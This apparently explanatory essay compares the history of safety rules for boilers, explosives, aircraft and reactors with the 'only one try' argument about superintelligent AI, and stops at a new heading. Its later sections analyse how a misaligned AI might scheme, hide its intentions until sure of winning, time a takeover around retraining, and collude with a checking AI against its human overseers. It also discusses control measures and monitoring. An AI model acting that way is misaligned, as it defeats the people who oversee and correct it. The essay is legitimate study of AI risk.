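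Parliament passed an act on dangerous goods that year, which classed nitroglycerine as specially dangerous, according to *History of Gunpowder Legislation in the United Kingdom*. The act dealt with carrying and storing such goods, but people also had to dispose of stock that had gone bad. In December 1867 the sheriff of Newcastle, John Mawson, who had studied chemistry, took charge of burying some deteriorated nitroglycerine on the Town Moor. It exploded, and Fordyce's *Town Moor Explosion* puts the death toll at eight, including Mawson and the town surveyor.

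On 30 June 1869 two carts of nitroglycerine blew up on the road from Carnarvon to Llanberis in North Wales. The Spectator reported that a wheel had landed 300 yards away, and asked whether any nitroglycerine was stored in London. Within weeks Parliament passed the Nitro-Glycerine Act, which banned imports for a limited time. An official notice of 1873 in The Gazette explains that nobody could make, sell, carry or possess nitroglycerine without a licence from a Secretary of State. The act covered anything that contained it, including dynamite, Nobel's more stable mixture of nitroglycerine and absorbent earth.

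A broader act in 1875 brought gunpowder, nitroglycerine, dynamite and fireworks under one law. According to *Explosives Acts*, a short account by a former licensing official, Parliament hurried the law through after a barge carrying five tons of gunpowder and six barrels of petroleum blew up on the Regent's Canal in London in 1874.

Disaster also came before rules for nitroglycerine in Britain, but the gap was three years rather than the decades it took with boilers. The cause was obvious, with no hidden crack for investigators to find. Few British businesses depended on nitroglycerine yet, so, as with French boilers, there were few owners to object. Scientific American's *Explosive Compounds for Engineering Purposes* noted in April 1869 that nitroglycerine was still being tested in England.

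### The Comet

The British airline BOAC began flying passengers in the de Havilland Comet in May 1952. The aircraft cruised so high that its cabin had to hold air at about 8¼ psi above the outside pressure, which made it a pressure vessel. By the hoop-stress formula, a cabin ten feet across with a skin about 0.03 inches thick carries a stress of about 16,500 psi. Every flight pressurized and depressurized the cabin, flexing its skin much as raising steam flexed the seam of a boiler.

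The aircraft met the rules of its day, which required the cabin to withstand a single load well above its working pressure but did not require a fatigue test. De Havilland exceeded these rules by designing the cabin to hold two and a half times the working pressure and testing a section at twice the working pressure. In 1953 it also fatigue-tested the section, which lasted about 18,000 cycles, more than an airliner would go through in its life.

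That result was misleading because de Havilland had used the same section for both tests. The earlier overload had stretched the metal at the corners of the windows. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin squeezed the stretched metal, which made it harder for cracks to start there. The Comets in service had not been through that overload.

On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near the Italian island of Elba, killing 35 people. BOAC grounded its Comets while engineers made dozens of changes, many to guard against fire, although nobody knew the cause. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later another Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21. The first aircraft had made about 1,290 pressurised flights and the second about 900.

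Government engineers at Farnborough then built a tank around a third Comet, filled the cabin and the tank with water, and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure. Like boiler inspectors, they used water so that a failure would not become an explosion. In June the cabin tore open from the corner of a window after about 3,060 cycles, including some 1,200 flights in service. The stress at the corner was more than 40,000 psi. The Royal Navy had meanwhile been raising the Elba wreck from the seabed, and engineers found a fatigue crack at the corner of an opening in its roof.

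So the Comet was covered by safety rules before its disasters, which exposed what those rules had left out. Engineers knew in 1952 that repeated loading cracks metal, but they had underestimated the stress at the windows and trusted a test that seemed to confirm their estimate. Investigators found the cause in months, compared with decades for boilers, because they had most of a wreck, an identical aircraft to test until it broke, and the authority to ground the remaining Comets. American airworthiness rules added fatigue requirements in 1956.

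### Reactors

Engineers set out to make reactors safe without having to learn from disasters. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) studied how American regulators dealt with nuclear power and four other risks for which trial and error seemed too dangerous. A reactor remains dangerous after the chain reaction stops because its fuel keeps producing heat. If the fuel loses its cooling water, it may melt and release radioactive material.

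In 1947 the US Atomic Energy Commission set up a committee of scientists under the physicist Edward Teller to judge whether planned reactors were safe. The committee wanted an empty zone around each reactor and a thinly populated zone beyond it, with larger zones for more powerful reactors. It objected to the Commission's proposal to build a large test reactor just outside Chicago, so the Commission built it in the Idaho desert instead. General Electric wanted to keep another reactor near its laboratory at Schenectady, New York, so its engineers offered to enclose the whole plant in a gas-tight steel sphere. Containment of this kind became standard for American nuclear power stations.

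Submarine reactors could not be kept far from people or housed in a containment sphere, so their designers relied on preventing accidents, using parts much stronger than necessary and a backup for every vital system. By the late 1950s the Commission required both prevention and containment for power stations on land, and the containment building had to withstand the "maximum credible accident". Regulators did not count a burst reactor vessel as a credible accident.

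In 1963 ASME, whose boiler code had grown out of the Brockton explosion, published a separate section for nuclear vessels, with detailed calculation of stresses and fatigue. Thomson says that nineteenth-century boilers seldom worked above 150 psi, while steam in modern power stations, including nuclear ones, can reach 2,400 psi. No vessel of a commercial power reactor has burst in service. The nuclear section is perhaps the best example of a strict code that came before the failure it was meant to prevent, though ASME could draw on more than a century of boiler explosions when writing it.

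Serious reactor accidents happened before 1963, but the new vessel rules would probably not have prevented the best known of them, because the reactors failed in other ways. At Chalk River, in Canada, operators' mistakes and faulty control rods let the power surge in a research reactor in December 1952, and part of its core melted. At Windscale, in north-west England, an air-cooled reactor caught fire in 1957 while operators were heating its graphite to release stored energy. The reactor had no pressure vessel and no containment building. Filters on the chimney caught part of the radioactive material, and later estimates of the cancers the fire caused range from dozens to more than 200. At SL-1, a small US Army reactor in Idaho, an operator lifted the central control rod too far by hand in January 1961. The power surged within a fraction of a second, and water hit the vessel's lid hard enough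 to throw the whole vessel about nine feet upwards. Three men died, but the remote site protected everyone else.

Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, had a reactor vessel built to the nuclear code and a containment building. In March 1979 maintenance workers accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling loop. The reactor shut down as designed, and a relief valve opened to lower the pressure. The valve then stuck open, but the control room instruments showed it as closed. Water boiled off and escaped through the valve for more than two hours. Emergency pumps had started to replace the water, but the operators thought the reactor was too full and turned them off. Low water and misleading gauges had also been familiar problems on steamboats.

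Part of the fuel broke up, but the containment building held most of the radioactive material. Morone and Woodhouse report that people within fifty miles received, on average, less than one per cent of their normal yearly radiation dose. They find the accident hard to interpret because the reactor survived half a dozen errors, as its designers had intended, but nobody had foreseen that particular sequence. Regulators had concentrated on huge, unlikely pipe breaks and paid too little attention to stuck valves and confused operators.

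In April 1986, operators at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, were running a test at low power with safety systems switched off. In that type of reactor, power could rise as the cooling water turned to steam. The water ran through about 1,700 separate tubes rather than one large vessel. When the reactor exploded, the building could not contain the blast. About 30 people died within months, and estimates of later cancer deaths start in the thousands.

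American nuclear power stations have never had an accident like that. But in December 1986 a corroded water pipe burst at the Surry plant in Virginia, well away from the reactor, and the hot water and steam killed four workers. Inspectors had not been checking such pipes for thinning.

### Where trial and error costs too much

Morone and Woodhouse found the same few strategies in case after case. Regulators limit the damage an error can do, allow wide safety margins, test what they can, concentrate on the worst risks, and watch for small failures. In their account, these measures support trial and error by keeping the errors small enough for people to learn from.

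Their best example is recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a tumour virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape, and he cancelled the experiment. Regulators later banned six classes of experiment and required containment for the rest. Researchers then used secure laboratories to test the worst cases they could think of, and regulators relaxed the rules as the results came in. Thousands of experiments had produced no known illness by the time the book appeared.

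This worked because laboratories could contain the organisms and test the danger directly. Reactors were harder to contain and harder to test. In 1966 American utilities ordered reactors about six times as powerful as any then running, and engineers could no longer guarantee that a containment building would survive a melted core. Regulators turned to preventing accidents, which meant imagining every sequence of faults that could cause one, and there was always another to consider. By one official estimate, the labour needed to build a reactor rose from 3.5 hours per kilowatt in the early 1970s to 8.5 for those due in the early 1980s, partly because of added safety requirements. Melting a reactor on purpose would not have settled the matter either, because a meltdown can take many courses and a test would show only one.

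Scientists could neither contain damage to the ozone layer nor run a realistic test of it, so protecting the layer depended on early warning. Some predicted from theory that certain chemicals would thin the layer, and the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing those chemicals before anyone had measured any damage. Few other countries followed, and by the mid-1980s the world was releasing as much of the chemicals as ever.

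*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that societies tend to manage a risk better when they understand its causal mechanism, even if the technology is new. The ozone ban fits this fairly well. The Comet fits less neatly, because engineers understood fatigue in general but badly misjudged the stress at one window corner.

### The atmosphere and Castle Bravo

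During the Second World War, physicists working on the atomic bomb asked whether its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and whether the energy released would spread the reaction around the world. Such a failure could not have been undone. According to Physics Today, Hans Bethe's estimates showed that the bomb would not be hot enough, but nobody had measured how readily the nuclei react. In 1982, according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Bethe said of the danger, "I didn't believe it from the first minute".

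The first test, Trinity, took place in July 1945. The Harvard president James Conant, who was watching, saw a flash so much longer than he expected that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had caught fire. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller did not write up the calculations in full until the following year, and their report stayed secret until the 1970s, so outsiders could not check it before then.

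Their argument compares two rates. Burning air gains energy when nitrogen nuclei fuse and loses it when hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the transparent air. The fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. The three physicists had no measurements of the reaction, so they assumed nearly the worst case, in which nuclei fuse whenever they touch. Even then, the loss was always greater. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints their conclusion that a self-sustaining reaction was unlikely "whatever the temperature to which a section of the atmosphere may be heated".

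The margin was smallest at roughly a hundred billion degrees, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But a bomb would also have to heat enough air to keep the energy from leaking away. The report considers a sphere 57 metres in radius, which contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. Heating the nuclei alone to that temperature takes the energy of more than 20,000 megatons of TNT, about a million times the yield of Trinity. In a fire that large, the escaping radiation would also pick up energy from the electrons and cool the air faster. The physicists still admitted that burning might spread in some more complicated way and asked for better measurements.

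Eight years later, American weapon designers seriously misjudged a different nuclear reaction. On 1 March 1954 they tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They expected about 6 megatons and got 15. They had counted on the lithium-6 in the fuel to produce tritium, which fuses easily, and assumed that the lithium-7 would do almost nothing. But the fast neutrons in the explosion split the lithium-7 too, making more tritium. Fallout reached more than 200 people on nearby atolls and the 23 crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died that September.

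The earlier calculation about the atmosphere was less of a gamble than the Bravo estimate. The Bravo designers made a best estimate and left out a reaction that mattered. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set an upper limit on the reaction they feared, so if nitrogen had behaved unexpectedly, the air would probably have been safer than they assumed. An error as large as Bravo's, a factor of two and a half, would also have been far too small to close the gap between any planned bomb and 20,000 megatons. But an upper limit still depends on having thought of every process that matters, and the Bravo designers missed one even though they worked in the same field and had more data.

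### Bias in the choice of cases

Whether rules or disasters came first often depends on which accidents and which rules are counted. In France, boiler rules came first if only French explosions count, but high-pressure boilers had been killing people in England since 1803. The Comet was subject to airworthiness rules from the start, but to fatigue rules only after 56 deaths. At American nuclear power stations, rules seem to have come first partly because the early accidents happened at military reactors or abroad.

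People also remember disasters, such as the Comet and Chernobyl, better than hazards that engineers dealt with in time, so a list of well-known cases will make disasters look more necessary than they were. Gene splicing was nearly left out of this section because it is not a high-energy technology.

Morone and Woodhouse's choice of cases leans the other way, because they set out to explain why the United States had avoided catastrophe and looked only at American civilian technologies. That leaves out Windscale, SL-1 and Chernobyl, as well as the 1984 chemical leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. In *And Grappling With Its Risks*, a review of their book, Lowrance pointed out that Chernobyl and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* both happened in 1986. Morone and Woodhouse acknowledged that some of the good record might be due to luck, or to harm not having shown up yet.

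The comparison also has a survivorship bias that choosing better cases can't remove. If the first nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere in 1945, nobody would be here to compare technologies. Any such list contains only failures that humanity survived, so it can't show how likely an irretrievable one is.

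## The "only one try" argument, premise by premise

Engineers can learn from a disaster as long as some of them survive it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* (2002) defines an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life from Earth, or drastically and permanently limit its potential. Bostrom argued that people had learned to deal with wars, epidemics and industrial accidents by trial and error, but that with existential risks "there is no opportunity to learn from errors." People would have to foresee the danger and pay to prevent it.

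Bostrom was writing about existential risks in general. One was a badly programmed superintelligence, which might turn the solar system into a giant calculator to solve a mathematical problem it had been given. He noted that meteors were an exception to his rule, because small ones have hit the Earth and help people estimate the risk from a large one. He saw no such precedent for most serious existential risks. Much of the later argument about AI concerns whether weaker AI systems can serve as a precedent.

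In 2022 Yudkowsky applied the point to AI in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. The version MIRI publishes adds two difficulties to Bostrom's. Developers have to align an AI, meaning give it goals that are acceptable to people, while it is too weak to be dangerous, and the alignment then has to last when the AI is strong. They also face a deadline. Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leading developer could build an AI able to destroy the world, five others could do it too.

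His standard for success was low. He would accept a powerful AI that did some enormously useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He also thought the solution might be simple. For decades, most neural networks used a complicated function inside each artificial neuron. Researchers then switched to one that replaces negative numbers with zero, which works much better. With a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of ideas as simple as that one, he thought people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. Without it, they would have to rely on trial and error.

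Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, divides the problem into Before, when an AI is too weak to take over, and After, when it is strong enough to. In May 2026 Yudkowsky wrote *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, mainly to answer people who thought he was denying that anyone could learn from weaker AI. He suggested "irretrievability" as a name that might be harder to misunderstand than "only one try".

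The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some AI system, or group of systems, will be the first that could take control from humanity if it tried.
2. If it is misaligned, it will try, and it will succeed.
3. People could not reverse the takeover.
4. Developers can safely test only AIs that have no real chance of taking over, and such tests differ from the dangerous case in ways that matter.
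5. What developers learn beforehand may therefore not be enough.

The conclusion is modest, because "may not be enough" fits a 1 per cent chance of disaster as well as a 99 per cent chance. Yudkowsky goes much further: he believes an attempt with anything like current methods will almost certainly fail.

### Two Mars probes and a line of forts

Nobody could visit the Viking 1 lander to repair it, so NASA's engineers built it to receive new software by radio. In November 1982, after the lander had worked on Mars for six years, controllers sent it an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander never received another message. Yudkowsky argues from this loss that having a way to correct mistakes does not make a project retrievable, because a mistake can disable the means of correction. A developer who plans to patch or switch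 off a misbehaving superintelligence takes the same risk, and the superintelligence might also resist.

One reader asked why a test on a replica had not caught the error. Another answered that NASA was short of time, since the battery would be ruined if it fully drained. Viking 1 is an odd example of failure, though, because no earlier spacecraft had worked on the Martian surface for more than a few moments. Its engineers had succeeded at something very hard without a second chance to fix the hardware. Yudkowsky accepts that extreme care sometimes achieves this.

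NASA launched the Mars Observer, an $813 million orbiter, in September 1992 and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that propellant vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes during the flight and exploded when controllers prepared to use the engine. NASA had experience of earlier probes, could test parts in vacuum chambers and understood the relevant physics and chemistry almost perfectly. But no test on Earth reproduced 11 months of slow leakage in weightlessness. Yudkowsky argues that NASA had learned a great deal, without which the probe would have failed much sooner, but not enough to prevent the failure.

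His third example is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building in 1929 to stop another German invasion. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected an army to need at least three days to get through it, and probably a week, which would leave France time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the German army came through faster than that, and France fell within weeks. Yudkowsky uses the defeat to answer people who say that AI developers will get many tries because they will build many systems. French soldiers had fought many battles and could lose one without losing the war, but France had only one try at the war as a whole and could not go back to 1929 to extend the forts.

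Several readers objected to the history, because the forts were meant to push a German attack into Belgium, where the French army could meet it, and the Germans did attack through Belgium. Yudkowsky replied that war games had shown the danger in the Ardennes, that the high command had dismissed them, and that this was enough to lose the war. His reply makes the example less clearly about novelty, because somebody had foreseen the failure. The defeat was also reversible, since France's allies freed it four years later, whereas humanity would have no outside allies if a superintelligence took over the world.

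### Does any AI have to be able to take over?

Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* defines the critical try by a *decisive strategic advantage*, which an AI has if it could kill or disempower all humans if it tried. People are safe until some AI has this advantage, because no AI can take over, but after that they are safe only if the AI chooses not to. The change may be gradual, with each new system more likely to succeed at taking over than the last, and people may not know when the first critical try is happening.

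Carlsmith distinguishes four ways AIs could have such an advantage. He counts copies of an AI as a single agent if they share a history and want the same results in the world, so one agent could run on many computers.

| Type of advantage | What a takeover would need | Can people prevent AIs from getting it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent acts without help from other AIs | Plausibly, if no agent becomes much more powerful than everyone else |
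| Coordination | Several agents are able to work together and do so | Harder, because people will probably use some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seize power at about the same time, without a joint plan | Harder still, because blocking communication between agents is not enough |
| Long-term correlation | Many agents seize power over a longer period, without a joint plan | Easier than over a short period, because people have time to notice and correct each case |

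Coordination among AIs is hard to rule out because defence against a superintelligent hacker may require another superintelligence. The more people rely on AIs for their defence, the more those AIs could do if they acted together. Carlsmith suggests giving some of the work to humans, ordinary technology and AI tools that do not pursue goals, and denying AIs private channels for plotting. But AIs might act at the same moment without any plot. A war could give many of them an opportunity at once, or one might start a rebellion and others might join because they expect it to succeed.

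Yudkowsky thinks that playing AIs off against each other will stop working once they are clever enough. In *AGI Ruin* he imagines one AI designing a machine and a second AI checking the design. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approved the design, and the checker could verify the commitment by examining the designer's code. Humans could not join such a bargain because they could not reason reliably about the code. Nobody has built AIs that can make binding promises on this scale, so this is a conjecture about what superintelligences could do.

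He also replies, more simply, that if people rely on AIs to restrain one another and the arrangement fails, nobody will be left to design a better one. He compares this to an aeroplane, whose wings keep it in the air without repealing gravity. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that having several AIs makes failure recoverable, but it does not show that some AI, or some alliance of AIs, must eventually gain a decisive advantage. Carlsmith thinks people could avoid the unilateral kind of advantage, but that if development continues unabated, some group of AIs will probably gain the coordination kind.

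A reader of Carlsmith's post worried that people could lose control without any AI gaining a decisive advantage. People might start a process, such as handing most research to AI assistants, and then be unable or unwilling to stop it when it went badly. This broadens the first premise, because a critical try could begin with a decision that seemed routine.

People could avoid the critical try by not building such systems, as Yudkowsky and Soares want. One reader of the 2026 essay replied that a worldwide ban would also allow only one try, because somebody less responsible might build a superintelligence in secret. But a ban would allow for some mistakes, because governments could find and close a gap in it, as long as they did so before anyone had finished building one.

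### Would a misaligned AI try, and would it succeed?

MIRI's introduction to *AGI Ruin* explains why an AI might seize power without hating anyone. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. An AI that wanted only to make paperclips would benefit from controlling factories and hiding its intentions until it was nearly certain of winning. This is called *instrumental convergence* because different final goals lead to the same intermediate ones.

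Alignment could also fail in less dangerous ways. A reader of the 2026 essay pointed out that an AI might cheat on its tasks, or behave erratically in unfamiliar situations, without wanting power. People could survive and correct such failures. So the argument depends on how likely a misaligned AI is to be a schemer, one that pretends to be aligned until it can take control. Carlsmith adds that training might not produce schemers by default. In that case the first critical try would be safe even if developers had never worked out how to prevent scheming, though they would still be taking a terrible risk if they went ahead without knowing whether training produces schemers.

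Another reader asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would also get only one try. It would be doing something new, against a society that nobody can predict well, and people might shut it down if it failed. The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes made a similar point about wars, in which both sides often get only one try. Germany's one try in 1940 worked. Having a single try therefore does not make failure likely, since in a contest between equals each side has about an even chance and only has to blunder less than the other.

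Readers gave several reasons why the contest might not be equal. One compared it to playing chess against a baby, where having only one game is no handicap. The reply was that an AI cannot rehearse a takeover against real human society the way a chess program can work through a game inside a computer. Another reader thought that an AI might get more than one try, because people might not notice a failed attempt or trace it to its source. If a pathogen it designed turned out to be harmless, for instance, the AI could try something else.

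An AI can also choose when to act. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky expects an AI to consider a takeover seriously only once it is confident of winning. An AI with a 30 per cent chance of success this year and a 90 per cent chance in three years should wait, unless it expects its developers to retrain or replace it first. Frequent replacement might therefore force a misaligned AI to act early, when it would probably fail, but its replacement might also be misaligned.

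Even so, people would have to recognise a failed attempt for what it was. One reader feared that companies would treat a series of clumsy attempts as ordinary security problems, and that each attempt would make the danger look more manageable and show later AIs what not to do. Byrnes doubted that even an obvious attempt would lead to lasting protection against the next one.

### What irreversibility adds

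Matthew Barnett, a forecaster of AI progress, asked in a comment on the essay whether there is any extinction risk that people get more than one chance to avoid. If "one try" means only that nobody can reverse extinction, it is true of every extinction risk and doesn't set AI apart. He gave three test cases: an asteroid arriving very soon, global warming that continues for a very long time, and genetically engineered humans who turn out to be intelligent psychopaths.

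Yudkowsky agreed that the asteroid gives people one try. He thought global warming was unlikely to kill literally everyone but was generally hard to reverse. Engineered humans could pose the same kind of problem as AI, though he expected it to be much easier to solve.

The most useful answer came from a reader who separated critical tries from time limits. A try is critical if making it is likely to prevent further tries. Launching a misaligned superintelligence is critical because the AI could stop people from building a better one. An asteroid usually imposes a time limit instead. If astronomers find it early enough, engineers can send a second mission after the first fails. AI development may involve both problems, since competition between developers limits the time and an AI takeover would prevent further tries. Yudkowsky thinks either problem alone would be a grave threat.

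Irreversibility alone is no reason to expect failure. Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a bottle of water. Someone killed by poisoned water can't learn from the mistake, but almost nobody worries about this, because the water is almost certainly not poisoned. A small experiment near a supervolcano is also a critical try if there is any chance that it could set off an eruption that killed everyone, but whether anybody should be afraid depends on how likely that is.

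### How much carries over from safe tests

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that many problems in aligning a superintelligence will not appear in weaker systems. One such problem is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers. If this problem appears about as early as the average one, roughly half of the problems will first appear after it, in AIs that may already be hiding them. Developers could try to produce these later problems in a laboratory beforehand, but they would have to think of every dangerous one, reproduce it accurately and find a solution that still worked in a much more capable AI.

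The 2026 essay argues that lending someone ten dollars shows very little about whether that person would steal a billion, because a thief who is after the billion will return the ten. An intelligent AI could likewise behave well until misbehaving was worth it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, commented that this sets AI apart from nearly every other kind of engineering, since a rocket does not try to work out whether it is on a test flight. He added that an AI might change even if it had never intended to deceive anyone. Many copies of it, working together for months, would encounter ideas and arguments that had never come up in testing, and these could alter what it wanted.

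Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, accepts that there will be a critical try. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), he objects that Yudkowsky often goes from this to claiming that people can learn nothing about alignment beforehand, which Christiano rejects. *AGI Ruin* says that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, but it is so pessimistic about the value of this information that the misreading is understandable. A reader who compared the two texts in 2026 called Christiano's summary a mild exaggeration.

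Yudkowsky's main reply is that developers can learn from safe testing and still not learn enough. Suppose, for example, that an alignment method has ten hidden flaws, any of which would be fatal in a superintelligence, and that safe testing gives developers a 90 per cent chance of finding and fixing each one. If the chances are independent, the probability of fixing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. It rises to 81 per cent if there are only two flaws, and to 90 per cent if there are ten but the chance of fixing each is 99 per cent. Testing greatly improves the odds in all three cases, but the first would probably still end in disaster.

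The numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, commented that the disagreement is about how much transfers from weak AI to strong AI, and that Yudkowsky's essay has no argument that could settle this. Sam Marks, another researcher, complained in 2022 that talk of a first critical try played down trial and error. In 2026 he said he also expects critical tries, but thinks work on weaker systems can substantially lower the risk at each one. He thinks Yudkowsky has never properly explained why it would not.

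People sometimes get complicated things right the first time. Carlsmith gives the example of the moon landing, which NASA prepared for by working in safer conditions that were similar enough to the real ones. But gradual steps help only if people can learn something about the later steps from the early ones. Byrnes gives the example of physicists who fear that a large nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth of the size, and then one a fifth, would not reassure them unless they knew how the danger grew with size. The physicists of the 1940s relied instead on a calculated upper limit, and there is no similar calculation for superintelligence.

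Many researchers also hope to hand alignment research to weaker AIs that are capable enough to make progress but still safe enough to control. One reader was surprised that Yudkowsky's essay ignored this idea, which may be the main reason for optimism among people who take the danger seriously. The same reader listed possible objections. AIs may be much better at making other AIs more capable than at making them safe, so developers would have to hold back while the safety work caught up. People might also need to trust the AIs before they could rely on their research. Greenblatt thinks most of the problem is handing the work to AIs that will do it well, without AIs taking over in the meantime.

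Interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI system, might let developers catch a scheming AI before it acts. Kokotajlo places much of his remaining hope in this, because early detection would turn a critical failure into an ordinary one. Yudkowsky had already objected in *AGI Ruin* that developers could discover murderous plans in a moderately powerful AI and still not know how to build a more powerful one without them. Detection would gain developers time, but they would have to use it rather than carry on for fear of being overtaken by a rival.

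### From a critical try to a probable failure

When one reader suggested that Yudkowsky called AI one-shot because earlier evidence would be worth so little, he said no. He meant only that a bad enough failure would be final. This is the weak claim, that there will be a critical try, and most of his critics accept it. The strong claim is that the try will probably fail. To get from one to the other, it helps to split the risk at a single critical try into three parts:

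chance of disaster = chance that the AI is misaligned despite testing × chance that it then tries to take over × chance that it succeeds

If these three probabilities are 90, 90 and 95 per cent, the chance of disaster is 77 per cent. If they are 30, 30 and 50 per cent, it is 4.5 per cent, still an appalling risk to take with everyone's life. The weak claim is true in both cases. Supporters of the strong claim therefore need separate evidence that testing will miss fatal flaws, that those flaws will lead to a bid for power and that people will be unable to stop it.

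Yudkowsky's case for the strong claim rests largely on how little anyone understands about how modern AI systems work inside. He writes that good engineers succeed at dangerous projects partly by refusing the ones they do not understand. An aerospace engineer would not agree to make a contagious virus that stops people from ageing, however careful NASA's procedures are, because science has no adequate theory of how such a virus would work. Yudkowsky thinks biologists understand ageing much better than AI researchers understand their own models. He compares the researchers to medieval alchemists, who also had many observations and some recipes that worked.

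Space engineering gives a rough idea of how often first attempts fail. A former aerospace engineer who commented on the essay reported that about half of the early cubesats, small satellites often built by universities, never made contact after launch or went silent within days. The failure rate later fell to around 20 per cent, partly because builders used parts that had already flown. Cubesats are much simpler than a Mars probe, but many of their builders were beginners. This record supports serious worry about first attempts, but not near-certain failure. Concluding that failure is nearly certain requires believing, as Yudkowsky does, that superintelligence is far harder than spaceflight.

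There may also be more than one critical try. Kokotajlo expects AIs to build their own successors, so each new generation could be misaligned even if the last was not. If each try independently had a one-in-three chance of failing, the chance of surviving two would be (2/3)², or 44 per cent. Another reader pointed out that if the tries never end, people have a chance of surviving indefinitely only if the risk falls fast enough that the risks have a finite sum. If the first try has a 10 per cent risk and each later one has half the risk of the one before, the chance of surviving them all is about 81 per cent. If the later risks are instead a half, a third, a quarter and so on of the first, disaster is eventually certain, though the chance of survival stays above half for more than 500 tries.

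Yudkowsky expects the series to end, because he thinks an AI above some level of ability could easily align its successors. He would count a less capable AI as a success if it could keep the world stable and recognise that it did not know how to align its successor.

Kokotajlo would put the chance of success at about two in three if developers faced a single critical try with only the usual amount of optimism. But he expects several critical tries, and the companies work in secret, understand their systems poorly and are racing one another. On their current plans, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 per cent. These are personal judgements, but much of his pessimism comes from circumstances that people could change. His estimate of the overall risk is lower because governments might agree on rules that slow the race. Developers could then test AIs in conditions much closer to real use,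 and add enough monitoring and backup that people could survive a failure and try again.

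## Does the boiler record count against the argument?

Nancy Leveson compared computers with steam boilers in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, long before the debate about superintelligence took its present form. She presented the paper at a conference in 1992 and published a journal version in 1994. Engineers had begun to let software control reactors, aircraft and medical machines. She thought they were building these systems faster than they were learning about them, as boiler makers had done.

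One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine. Other machines of its type had hardware that blocked overdoses, but its designers trusted software to do this. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave massive overdoses in seven accidents, and four people died before the manufacturer added hardware protection. Leveson preferred the approach of a Canadian power company, whose program for shutting down a reactor had about 6,000 lines of very simple code. A British program for the same purpose had 100,000 lines and also ran the reactor's normal controls. Engineers could check the small program thoroughly, and she wanted them to add complexity only as they gained experience.

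The comparison began as a warning. Leveson called trial and error "a very slow way to accumulate knowledge" and argued that safe high-pressure steam had needed better science as well as experience. She also saw that the comparison might not hold, because computers were starting to control systems in which "even a few accidents may be disastrous".

### "Only" as hard as a steam engine

Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, drew a graph of how hard it might be to align a superintelligent AI. From easiest to hardest, its levels are trivial, the steam engine, the Apollo moon programme, P versus NP (a famous problem in the theory of computation) and impossible. Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, puts faults that developers can easily detect and train away at the two lowest levels, and expects developers to cope with those. But he thinks alignment could still be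 as hard as Apollo. The AIs that have misbehaved so far mostly wrote down their bad reasoning where people could read it, and later ones may hide it better.

If developers can no longer tell whether an AI is aligned, they will need a training method they already trust before they use it on the AI that matters. Hubinger calls this "one-shotting alignment". He suggests testing the method on *model organisms*, AIs that researchers have deliberately given a known fault. The Franklin Institute did something similar when it burst boilers in a quarry. But while steam behaves the same way in a quarry as on a river, a stronger AI may not fail in the way a model organism does.

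Michael Dickens replied to Hubinger in January 2026 with *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*. He asks readers to imagine that it is 1765 and they have to build the first steam-powered vehicle, knowing only about steam pumps, and will die if they get it wrong. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built such a vehicle in 1769, without brakes, and is said to have crashed it into a wall. In Dickens's AI version, developers find and fix the faults in one system, then build a superintelligence clever enough to pass the tests that exposed those faults. He puts the chance of extinction at about 10 per cent even if alignment is easy and the methods also work on superintelligence.

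Some readers thought Dickens had misread the graph. One argued that Olah's scale probably already counts the difficulty of having no second try, so a problem that allows only one try would not belong at the steam-engine level. Another took the levels to mean total effort, measured in something like person-hours. A different objection was that developers will train many smaller AIs of a similar design before they train a superintelligence. New fatal faults could appear at any step, but they are not necessarily likely.

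The boiler record bears mainly on the idea of total effort. The amount of work a problem takes is separate from the number of failures along the way. Apollo took far more work than boiler safety, yet its first attempt to land people on the Moon succeeded, while Britain alone recorded 904 boiler explosions by the end of 1869. A problem at the steam-engine level might therefore need only a modest amount of work and still be beyond people who could not survive the failures. Dickens is right about that, but the history of steam doesn't show how likely a superintelligence is to have a fatal fault that its predecessors lacked.

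### Does slow adoption leave time to learn?

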